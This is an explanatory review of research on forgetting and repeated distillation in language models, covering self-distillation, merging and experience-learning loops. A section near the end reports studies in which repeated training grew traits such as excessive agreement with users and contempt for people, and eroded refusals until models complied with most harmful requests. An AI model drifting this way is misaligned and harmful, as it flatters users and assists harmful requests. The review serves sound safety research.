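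The explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and some are closer than others to what the model already does. In this invented example, a model has to name an even number from 1 to 6:

| | 2 | 4 | 6 | Odd numbers | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Nearby solution | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Distant solution | 1% | 1% | 94% | 4% | 2.40 |

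Both solutions are right 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning tends towards the one closer to the original model. That model answers 2 four times as often as 4, so it is rewarded for 2 four times as often, and the proportions among the right answers stay roughly the same. If a teacher's answers all happen to be 6, fine-tuning on them leads to the solution further from the original model.

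The last column uses the measure that best predicted forgetting in the experiments:

average over new questions q of KL( p_start(· | q) ‖ p_θ(· | q) ),

where p_start gives the probabilities of the model before the new training. In a small test with pictures, a curve based on this number accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent. It requires only new questions, so a designer could track it without keeping any old data.

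In the picture test, a network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. Each digit therefore had several correct labels, and the researchers could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original answers. When they fine-tuned the network on those labels, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning, even though the labels were off-policy. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the new answers are from the old ones, and that on-policy training is one way to keep them close.

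Reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, also makes wrong answers less likely, but this does not appear to explain why it causes less forgetting. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as reinforcement learning, while an off-policy method that also penalized wrong answers behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2025) also credits on-policy data. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that Chen's team attributed the benefit to this data and not to an explicit penalty on KL divergence.

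Nobody has explained exactly why a larger change in a model's answers to new questions should harm its answers to unrelated old ones. *RL's Razor* leaves that open, along with whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### A model that teaches itself from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced a method that needs only demonstrations. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT, gives the model a question together with an expert's answer to it and asks for a response of its own. The model with the demonstration is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The student writes an answer y, and training reduces

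L(θ) = average over q and y of Σ KL( p_T(· | c, q, y so far) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y so far) ), where the sum is over the words of y.

This is context distillation with two changes. The helpful text c is a different demonstration for each question, and training compares the two sets of probabilities on the student's own answer. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not improve along with the student, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

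The method depends on the teacher being good but not very different from the student. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42 percent right without a demonstration and 100 percent with one. The KL divergence between the teacher, which is the model given a demonstration, and the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

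Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. They scored each skill on a scale where 0 was the original model's accuracy and 1 was the best that either method reached. With SDFT, the model improved on each new skill and kept its accuracy on the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined rapidly once training moved to the next. The scale shows whether a gain lasted, but not its size in percentage points. Training on three skills in turn is also a much shorter sequence than 100 rounds.

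SDFT also taught facts well. After training on articles about natural disasters of 2025, the model answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80 percent. SDFT required about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much training time as ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had three billion weights, but 4 points better when it had seven billion and 7 points better when it had 14 billion.

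Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable balance between retention and learning when they tested SDFT on four models in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. After training on tool use, SDFT preserved general abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning in three of the models. But averaged over tool use and three science subjects, every model learned less with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, which limits its use in an amplification loop, where the student has to learn each new round. With Llama 3.1 8B, SDFT kept the average on general tests at 66.0 percent, but tool use fell from 52.6 to 35.1 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised tool use to 66.0 percent and lowered the general average by only 2 points.

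Zhu and colleagues also tried an off-policy version, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each word of the demonstration. This version learned more on average than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models, and it preserved slightly more general ability. Some of the benefit of self-distillation therefore seems to come from learning the teacher's full probability distribution, regardless of who wrote the text.

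### Four subjects in turn

The most serious evidence against self-distillation comes from a longer sequence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a four-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in that order. They used a close relative of SDFT called self-distillation policy optimization, in which the teacher sees a correct solution that the model produced earlier. They compared it with a standard form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, which rewards whole answers. These are the scores on problems from a mathematics contest, in percent:

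| After training on | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation, frozen teacher | Self-distillation, fast-changing teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Mathematics | 44.7 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Science | 54.9 | 49.3 | 21.3 |
| Tool use | 56.2 | 41.1 | 0 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 34.4 | 0 |

The model trained by self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned mathematics fastest, then lost nearly all of the gain. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9 percent before any training to 37.4 percent immediately after training on tool use, and to 9.9 percent after training on coding. It retained its science performance, scoring 70.7 percent. The model trained by reinforcement learning finished above its starting level on all ten tests.

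With the fast-changing teacher, the model collapsed during the tool-use stage. It kept repeating the typesetting command for boxing a final answer, which the mathematics and science prompts had required but the tool-use prompts did not. This teacher was a running average of the student's weights, like the one in the 2018 experiments, but it moved 5 percent of the way to the latest weights at every step. After 50 steps, its starting weights make up only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of the average. If the student starts to overuse a phrase, the teacher soon does too, and its probabilities then reinforce the phrase in the student. Training on every word makes this worse because a common phrase is reinforced many times in each answer. When Wang and colleagues put coding third instead of tool use, the model kept much of its ability in other subjects, though its tool use still fell almost to zero.

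Restart-and-freeze, the proposed remedy for unstable teachers, updates the teacher from the student every ten steps and keeps it fixed in between. A gradual update of 5 percent per step moves the teacher about 40 percent of the way to a fixed student in ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Making the same 40 percent move all at once raised the contest score from 34.4 to 55.0 percent. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 57.5 percent, slightly better than the frozen teacher's 56.4. These results come from training on mathematics alone, so they don't show that the remedy prevents forgetting across several subjects.

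An unstable teacher also can't explain the fall from 56.4 to 34.4 percent, because that teacher was frozen. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which the even-number example illustrates. If the teacher is shown 6 as the solution, it will favour 6 even when the student has written 2, which is also correct. The student then moves towards the more distant solution even though it is training on its own text. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's target is usually further from the original model than the closest distribution with the same success rate, and never closer.

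The learning rate may also be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues took their rates from earlier work on self-distillation, and used a rate ten times higher for self-distillation than for reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can determine whether forgetting is mild or severe, so Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the learning rate.

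A teacher that knows the solution can also train a student to doubt its work too little. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with teachers that had seen full solutions. All five scored lower on contest mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The smallest model improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when a larger teacher without the solution corrected its text, but fell to 35.0 percent when the same teacher could see the solution. A teacher that can see the solution has no need to reconsider, so it gives lower probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe". The student then checks its work less, even though it doesn't have the solution. Scores fell less when the teacher saw only the final answer.

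### Merging the new weights with the old

A designer can also train off-policy and then undo part of the change. In the simplest form of model merging, the final weights are

θ_merged = θ_old + λ · (θ_trained − θ_old),

with λ between 0 and 1. In the two-weight model, going halfway gives (0.25, 0.5), the same poor compromise as the penalties in the last section.

Large networks can do better than that. When Wang and colleagues merged their self-distilled mathematics model halfway back into the original, the merged model kept 80 percent of the gain on the contest problems, and the loss on a set of graduate-level science questions shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7.

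Wu and colleagues developed this idea into a method called grafting. They fine-tune an earlier copy of the model, the donor, from before the training that taught it to follow instructions and reason. They then add the donor's weight change to the finished model:

θ_merged = θ_finished + λ · M(θ_donor after training − θ_donor).

M can optionally set to zero the weight changes most likely to damage old abilities, which it identifies as those with the highest Fᵢ · Δᵢ². Here Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and Fᵢ is the importance measure from elastic weight consolidation.

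A donor is used because a finished model may handle new questions with the parts of the network it has practised most in recent training. In a simple model with one part for each of two tasks, suppose the old task's part contributes a share ε of the answer to a new question. The training signal to that part is then ε/(1 − ε) times the signal to the new task's part. The old part gets a quarter as much signal as the new one if its share is 20 percent, and a nineteenth as much if its share is 5 percent. In tests with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published many intermediate versions, the best donors were versions from before the end of pretraining.

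Wu and colleagues taught a small reasoning model 1,125 facts about an invented world and measured how well it retained its earlier ability in contest mathematics. Grafting taught the facts almost perfectly while keeping mathematics at or above its original level. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts equally well but damaged the mathematics. Self-distillation preserved nearly all of the mathematics but taught fewer facts, consistent with the findings of Zhu's team. On hard mathematics, grafting did better than self-distillation on both new and old problems, and it trained about ten times faster because the student did not have to generate any text.

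The experiments show that on-policy data is not necessary for good retention, but they don't establish how grafting compares with SDFT. In the version of self-distillation they tested, the model saw the demonstration while writing its answers, whereas SDFT's student writes without it. The training data for the facts also included 1,533 worked mathematics solutions, which were a form of rehearsal for the contest tests, although every method was trained with them.

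They also taught only one new task at a time. In the 100-set experiment by Zhang and colleagues, merged adapters preserved very little without rehearsal. Those adapters did not come from an early donor, so grafting might last longer, but the result is a reason not to assume that a merge that works once will work 100 times.

### Which results apply to amplification?

The favourable and unfavourable results on self-distillation conflict less than they seem to, because they compare it with different methods. SDFT caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, while in *Denser ≠ Better* self-distillation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested all three methods on the first three subjects, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The average score began at 51.6 percent and ended at 71.8 percent with reinforcement learning, 11.6 percent with self-distillation and zero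 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Several other conditions differed as well:

| | SDFT experiment | *Denser ≠ Better* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers without long reasoning | Mainly one that reasons at length |
| Sequence | Three skills | Four subjects, including long mathematics problems |
| Teacher's weights | Slow running average | Frozen, or changing by 5 percent per step |
| Teacher's extra information | An expert's answer | The model's own earlier solution |
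| Main measure of difference | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with a mixture of the two |

How quickly the teacher is updated could matter a great deal. Zhu's team, following SDFT, moved the teacher 1 percent of the way toward the student at each step. Wang and colleagues got good results at that rate when training on mathematics alone, but their main comparison over four subjects used only 0 and 5 percent. The model matters too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the four subjects with OLMo-3-7B-Think, self-distillation with a frozen teacher ended at an average of 45.6 percent, almost where it had started, while reinforcement learning reached 59.9 percent.

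An amplification loop could easily have a stable teacher. The running average in the 2018 experiments changed less per step than any of the moving teachers here. Separate rounds would work much like restart-and-freeze, because the copies of X would stay fixed during a round and be replaced at the end. But the trained student still becomes the next teacher, so over many rounds a fault can return in the same way, though more slowly.

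The designer also chooses the order of tasks. The 2018 experiments mixed all the powers throughout, which avoided the kind of task sequence that caused the damage in *Denser ≠ Better*. Training a general model on one subject after another would reintroduce it.

Reinforcement learning has the best record for retention in these comparisons, but amplification is meant for questions without an outside score. The amplified system could score X's answers itself, but its mistakes would then become mistakes in the reward. On-policy distillation suits amplification better. X would write an answer, and a copy of X that had read the subanswers would correct it. But this teacher would have information that the student lacks, and Kaur and colleagues found that reasoning models trained under that condition learned to check their work less.

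On-policy training also helps less when only one answer is right. There are many good plans for a transit system, so X could learn one close to what it would already have written. The only right answer for σ⁴(1) is 7. If X gives 7 a probability of 10 percent and the wrong answer 2 a probability of 90 percent, raising 7 to 96 percent means a KL divergence of about 2.6, however X learns it. That is larger than the divergence for the distant solution in the even-number example, and amplification is partly meant to make corrections like this.

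## What happened when models were distilled round after round?

In the last section's task sequences, the subject changed from one stage to the next. In iterated amplification the teacher changes too, because each round's student becomes the next round's teacher. Several groups ran such loops with language models in 2026, mostly using written notes to help the model. Some models improved throughout the experiment, but others improved for a round or two and then got worse, sometimes with the same training method as models that kept improving.

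### Loops that kept improving

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models learn two grid games without knowing the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares to reach a goal while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target on a six-by-six grid. The models received a list of possible moves in their instructions and a description of the result after each move.

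In each round, the model played many games, then read 15 to 50 of them and wrote notes on the likely rules and how to win. The round ended with on-policy context distillation, in which the teacher was a frozen copy of the model that could read the notes. The trained model then played new games and wrote the notes for the next round.

Before distillation, Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3 percent of its Frozen Lake games on new maps. It won 23.8 percent when given its own notes, and 31.1 percent without them after distillation. Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled model did better than the model with notes because it trained on games that the notes did not cover. Its success rate rose again in later rounds, up to three in total, and its answers shrank to about 70 percent of their original length. A larger model, with four billion weights, went from 7.5 to 21.4 percent on Sokoban in the first round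 and also kept improving.

To check for forgetting, the researchers tested the Frozen Lake model's general ability to follow instructions over two rounds. Its score stayed close to its starting point. An off-policy version, which trained on the teacher's moves, learned the game less well and clearly lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

The notes were useful even when they were wrong. The published examples for Sokoban describe the box as an obstacle and tell the player to walk to the target, but the aim is to push the box there. A player who follows this advice may sometimes push the box the right way by accident. Distillation can put such a mistake into the model's weights along with the rest of the notes, and that model then writes the next round's notes.

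Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) reported a larger gain over more rounds in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, using an off-policy method called Experience Distillation. In each of five rounds, a model played six text adventure games four times each and could read the records of its earlier attempts. A copy of the model, given a condensed version of these records, then went back through the attempts and wrote what it would now do at each point. The student learned to make these decisions without the records, which the researchers discarded before the next round. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0.

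Every round used the same six games, which were also the test. The results are strong evidence that gains can build up in the weights when tasks keep returning, as the old powers did in the 2018 permutation experiments. The experiment didn't test whether the model would still remember a game after several rounds without it.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the learning was specific to the practised tasks. After one round on 749 software problems, a model solved 51.4 percent of those problems at the first attempt, up from 5.3 percent. On 494 other software problems, its score rose from 4.6 to 8.8 percent.

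### Loops that got worse

Chen, Yang and colleagues tried a similar loop on harder tasks in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026). Their models, with four and eight billion weights, answered questions by searching the web, reading pages and running small programs. A larger outside model, DeepSeek-V4, usually wrote the notes on these attempts. On-policy context distillation worked well in the first round, but performance then declined.

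Notes on general strategies gave longer-lasting gains than notes on the details of individual attempts. With the detailed notes, later models performed worse than the untrained one. In a sample of those notes, 94 percent contained names or other text specific to one question, and 74 percent contained particular web addresses or sites.

The timing of the notes also mattered. When the teacher had all of them from the beginning, the model after three rounds answered 64 percent of questions without searching. Chen and colleagues think advice about finishing a search influenced the teacher when it should still have been starting one. When a program selected notes to suit each step, the model never skipped the search.

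Performance could still fall even when the notes were general and well timed. The researchers attributed the remaining problem to on-policy training itself. If a student has spent ten steps looking in the wrong place, a teacher can improve the eleventh step but can't show what a good search looks like from the start. After one on-policy update, the student's attempts grew from an average of 2.5 turns to 21.9, although the teacher needed only 4.5.

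The researchers therefore had the teacher carry out whole searches and trained the student on the successful ones. With this off-policy method, the gains lasted from round to round. However, part of the benefit may come from filtering out failed searches, and amplification often lacks a way to recognize success. It is also unclear which model generated the searches. In the main description of the method, the researchers describe the teacher as a copy of the student with notes, but in an appendix they write that DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's searches. If it did, the student was learning from a stronger model and not only from its own improvement.

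The broadest evidence of decline comes from *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran several earlier methods for three rounds each, including Online Experiential Learning, Experience Distillation and a version of self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the method that did badly over four subjects in the last section. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and TextCraft, a text version of crafting in Minecraft. Each round had 30 training updates on new attempts by the latest model.

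On chores in unfamiliar surroundings, these were the percentages of tasks that the models completed without notes:

| Method | Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | Qwen3-4B | 39.6 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Online Experiential Learning | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| Experience Distillation | Qwen3-4B | 39.6 | 43.2 | 31.5 | 18.2 |
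| Experience Distillation | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| SDPO | Qwen3-4B | 39.6 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 |
| SDPO | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |

Each of the three methods had six final scores, one for each combination of two model sizes and three sets of test tasks. Seventeen of the eighteen scores were below the corresponding score after round 1, and ten were below the untrained model's. Some of the drops were tiny, such as the one point that Experience Distillation lost on TextCraft. The reported error ranges come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

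Repeated training alone does not explain the decline. On household chores, training a model on its own successful attempts, without a teacher that had notes, brought little improvement but caused no collapse. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 60.4 percent on unfamiliar chores after round 1 and 63.8 percent after round 3.

### Losing the ability to use help

A model's unaided performance is how well it does alone, and its assisted performance is how well it does with the help it gets as a teacher, such as notes. Context distillation directly trains only unaided performance. But the same weights produce both, so a change that improves the model's answers without notes can also change how it responds to notes.

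Jin and colleagues tested models from successive rounds on the same 128 household tasks, with and without notes that the original model had written. The models had trained with a modified form of Online Experiential Learning. It taught only the 5 percent of steps where the notes changed the teacher's predictions most, and gave equal weight to each attempt that contained such steps. One version also had a retention term, a penalty for changing the model's behaviour with notes. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

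| After round | No retention: unaided | No retention: assisted | Retention: unaided | Retention: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6 | 49.2 | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

Without retention, assisted performance fell from 61.5 percent after round 1 to 44.8 percent after round 3. Amplification works only if the help makes the model better than it is alone, but after round 2 the notes had started to make it worse, by 6 points. That model was the teacher for round 3, in which unaided performance dropped by 13 points.

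With retention, assisted performance rose from 58.9 to 70.3 percent. The round 3 teacher scored 6 points higher with notes than without, and its student improved again.

The retention term is

R(θ) = average of KL( p_θ(· | c, h, y so far) ‖ p_T(· | c, h, y so far) ),

where c is the notes, h is the history of the attempt, y is the response, and the average runs over the words of each response, the steps of each attempt and the attempts in a batch. The teacher's probabilities, p_T, come from the frozen model at the start of the round. Unlike in the distillation loss, the student sees the notes here too. At the beginning of a round the student and teacher are identical, so R is zero, and it grows only if training changes how the student uses the notes. The total loss is the distillation loss plus λR, with λ set to 0.5 for the household tasks.

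This is an output penalty like those discussed earlier, applied to prompts that include the help. With the penalty's strength, λ, set to 0.01, unaided performance after three rounds was 49.7 percent, compared with 67.2 percent at 0.5 and 63.3 percent at 1. In the first round, the full method took about 23 percent more computation than Online Experiential Learning alone.

In a control experiment, the researchers applied the same penalty to prompts without notes, so that it resisted changes in unaided behaviour. After round 3, unaided performance was 65.9 percent, too close to the 67.2 percent of the version that protected assisted performance to separate the two. Assisted performance was 62.2 percent, well below the other version's 70.3 percent. Most of the improvement in unaided performance over three rounds therefore came from limiting change, whichever behaviour the penalty protected. A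 better assisted model might make a larger difference in later rounds, when it would be the teacher.

The test also does not measure teaching directly. A model could complete fewer tasks with notes and still give good corrections at the steps that matter. The fixed notes came from the original model, so they may also have been less useful to a model that had improved. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover how well a model writes notes or later teaches.

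Chen and colleagues nevertheless found the same pattern in web research. Models whose teachers had received all the notes at once got worse over the rounds, both with and without notes. Models whose teachers had received suitable notes at each step could still benefit from new ones. Results from two kinds of task therefore support testing a student both with and without such help before making it the next teacher.

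### Why did the same methods give opposite results?

Online Experiential Learning improved over successive rounds in the original experiments, but in the rerun it ended below its first-round score in every test. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Dong and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two small grid games | Household chores and crafting |
| Longest attempt | 5 turns | 30 steps |
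| Notes | Collected from 15 to 50 games | A summary of one attempt, used to train on that attempt |
| Success before training | About 7 percent in the cases reported | 40 to 64 percent |
| Reasoning at length before answering | Yes, in three of four models | No |
| Updates per round | 20 or 100, chosen for each model and game | 30 |

The notes are probably an important difference. Notes from many games have to describe rules that hold on every map, while a summary of one attempt can mostly record where things were that time. Chen and colleagues found that such details helped briefly and then did harm. In the original Sokoban experiment, distilling raw records of play raised success only from 7.5 to 7.8 percent.

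The low starting scores may also have helped. A model that wins 7 percent of its games has little skill to lose, and learning to avoid holes improves its play everywhere. The household models could already do many of their tasks, so a bad update could do more damage. The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because the model that improved at Sokoban received 100 updates per round, more than three times as many as in the rerun.

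The clearest difference between Experience Distillation and the rerun is repetition. The text adventure model played the same six games in every round and was tested on them. If it forgot a step in one game, it had four more attempts at that game in the next round. In the rerun, the model attempted each of a round's training tasks once and was tested on other tasks. Gou and colleagues also used their own base model and prompted the teacher to reason for longer, and either choice could have made the teacher more reliable.

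The experiments do not settle whether the student should write the training text (on-policy) or the teacher should (off-policy). On the grid games, Dong and colleagues got better results when the student wrote it. On two text adventures, Gou and colleagues found that on-policy training recovered only 9.1 and 0.4 percent of the benefit of having the records, compared with 96.7 and 98.4 percent for their off-policy method. They suspect that the student seldom made the good decisions that the records suggested, so the teacher had little chance to reinforce them. A student will reach most of the useful positions on a nine-square grid by chance, but may never reach the ones it needs in a long adventure. In the rerun, both Online Experiential Learning, which was on-policy, and Experience Distillation, which was off-policy, declined.

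No experiment here varied all these conditions one at a time. The results fit the idea that repeated distillation is safer when the lessons are general or the tasks recur often, but the models, tasks and notes changed together.

### When should the student become the teacher?

A frozen teacher can become unsuitable before its round is over. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a teacher that could read a full solution. The student's average on three sets of contest problems reached 22.2 percent after 140 updates, then fell to 9.1 percent by update 200. During training, the KL divergence between student and teacher grew from 0.07 to 0.70. According to the researchers, the student's writing changed while the teacher stayed the same, so the teacher's corrections became misleading as the text grew less like its own.

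The proposed remedy is to stop early and use the student, without access to the solutions, as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which learns from it on-policy. In the main experiment with this model, the average rose from 18.1 percent to 19.6 after the first stage and 24.0 after the second. The new student did better than its teacher even though the teacher had no extra help. Because it started from the original model, the new student did not inherit any damage in the first student's weights, although it could still copy the first student's mistakes.

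Replacing the teacher too often is also harmful. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) compares three teacher schedules for a model that answers questions about pictures and the positions of things in them. Replacing the teacher after every update led to collapse, and keeping one teacher for all rounds brought no further gains after the first round. The student kept improving only when the teacher stayed fixed within each round and changed between rounds, which is how amplification works when it runs in separate rounds.

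*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a more gradual design. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student's weights, and both models carry over from round to round. The teacher also generates a new set of problems for each round. As in the 2018 experiments, the averaging filters out brief changes but not lasting mistakes.

In all these loops except the second stage of *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher has extra information. *LoOPSD* (2026) instead gives the teacher extra computation by running some of the network's layers repeatedly. Because this computation uses the model's own layers, its effect can change as the model learns, much as Amplify(X) changes with X. After training, which could last several rounds, a model with 1.7 billion weights beat its first teacher on school mathematics at all six limits on the length of its reasoning. A model with eight billion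 weights matched or beat its first teacher in most cases. Amplification depends on results like these, but comparing the last student with the first teacher doesn't show whether the student lost anything between rounds.

### What happens to traits and refusals?

Repeated rounds of training can also change a model's character. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied whether a trait grows over such rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained the first model on a few examples to give it one of seven traits, such as excessive agreement with the user, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. They then trained each new model on the previous model's answers to questions.

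In most experiments, each new model started from the original weights, so the trait could reach it only through the text it trained on. Usually the trait stayed about the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also hard to reproduce. With 24 examples at the start, superstitious optimism increased in some runs, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth round. The researchers also took one run in which the trait had grown and repeated it ten times with new random choices, and the trait did not grow in any of the repeats.

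In the longest runs, which lasted 20 rounds, a mystical and effusive tone persisted to the end when there was enough data. This is encouraging evidence that imitation can pass on a trait many times without losing it. But a tone can appear in almost any answer, so every batch of text contains many examples of it. An ability to square permutations, by contrast, would reach the next model only if someone asked about permutations or if the ability left traces in other answers.

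When the weights carried over between rounds and the training used preferences, however, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, and the answers often remained coherent. This training made answers like the latest model's more likely and answers like the original model's less likely. Restarting from the original weights each round mostly stopped the growth. Roe and colleagues explain that ordinary imitation has a fixed target and loses a little each time, whereas preference training pushes further in the same direction every round.

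Amplification partly resembles both. X imitates its teacher, but the help makes the teacher's answers differ from those X would have given alone. If H's way of combining answers always favours caution, for instance, each round may make X a little more cautious.

Such drift compounds when each student becomes the next teacher. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer 95 percent of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, and the help lowers those odds by a tenth. If the teacher stays fixed, a student that imitates it perfectly gives that kind of answer 94.5 percent of the time, however many rounds are run. If the student becomes the teacher after each round, the odds shrink by a tenth every time. After 50 rounds they are 19 · 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.1 to 1, and the model gives that kind of answer only 9 percent of the time.

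In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied two open models with 14 billion weights that were initially safe on every training question. Repeated self-distillation with harmless extra text gradually made the models comply with more harmful requests. On a standard safety test, compliance rose from 26 percent to as much as 94 percent in one model and from 31 to 97 percent in the other. The models' scores on school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall.

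Compliance rose when the extra text was comments from simulated users who welcomed refusals, from 31 to as much as 64 percent in one model, but not when it was an explicit instruction to refuse. Compliance also did not rise when the researchers kept the teacher frozen, which supports their view that small shifts were building up. The increase was larger in larger models, up to 32 billion weights, perhaps because larger models respond more strongly to the text they are given.

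In these experiments the teacher changed at every update, while amplification in separate rounds changes it much less often. Changing it less often should slow the drift, but would not stop a push in the same direction every time. The retention term in *ReSAIL* might not stop it either, because it compares the student with the latest teacher, which may already have drifted. A copy from before the first round would be a better reference for refusals, since the designer does not want those to change as X learns. The designer would also have to test refusals separately, because good mathematics scores did not show that refusals had been preserved.

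### From a few rounds to many

Early gains were a poor guide to later rounds. When Jin and colleagues used only their selection of informative steps, without retention or the balancing of attempts, the success rate on familiar household tasks rose from 40.1 percent before training to 66.4 percent after round 1 and 69.0 percent after round 2. It then fell to 50.5 percent, a drop that an experiment with only two rounds would have missed.

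The same caution applies to the version that was still improving after three rounds. Its scores on those tasks rose to 62.2, 70.1 and then 74.2 percent, gains of 22.1, 7.9 and 4.1 points. If each later gain were half the one before, the score would level off at about 78 percent, but it could equally begin to fall in round 4. A small, steady loss, like the 2 percent forgetting per round in the earlier example, would also be hard to see after only three rounds.

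These experiments also measured a narrower kind of retention than amplification needs. Each round trained the model on more of the same sort of task, and the tests covered either that sort of task or general abilities from before the loop. None of them tested whether the model still knew, at the end, something it was taught only in round 1. Its score on household tasks could therefore rise even if it had lost a particular lesson, or fall because of bad training in the latest round rather than forgetting.

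Question decomposition would change the balance of risks. A helper with notes can be useful even if the model does badly alone, but H's help consists of answers that copies of X give without assistance, so their mistakes would go directly into the next round's targets. Losing the ability to use help should matter less when a person or a separate program combines the subanswers, but it would matter again in designs like the transit example, where a copy of X reads the subanswers and writes the final answer.

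It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger models. The students in the loops with notes had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, apart from the unnamed models of Gou and colleagues. Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights, but they studied traits and mostly restarted from the original weights. Larger models might teach better because they use notes more effectively, but misalignment grew with size, which suggests that they could also absorb unwanted effects of the help more strongly.

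The permutation problem would allow a much more direct test that needs few resources. An experimenter could teach squares and cubes in the first round only, move to a higher band of powers in each later round, and keep measuring every band with and without help. A program can check every answer, and larger permutations with higher powers would provide enough bands for 20 rounds or more.
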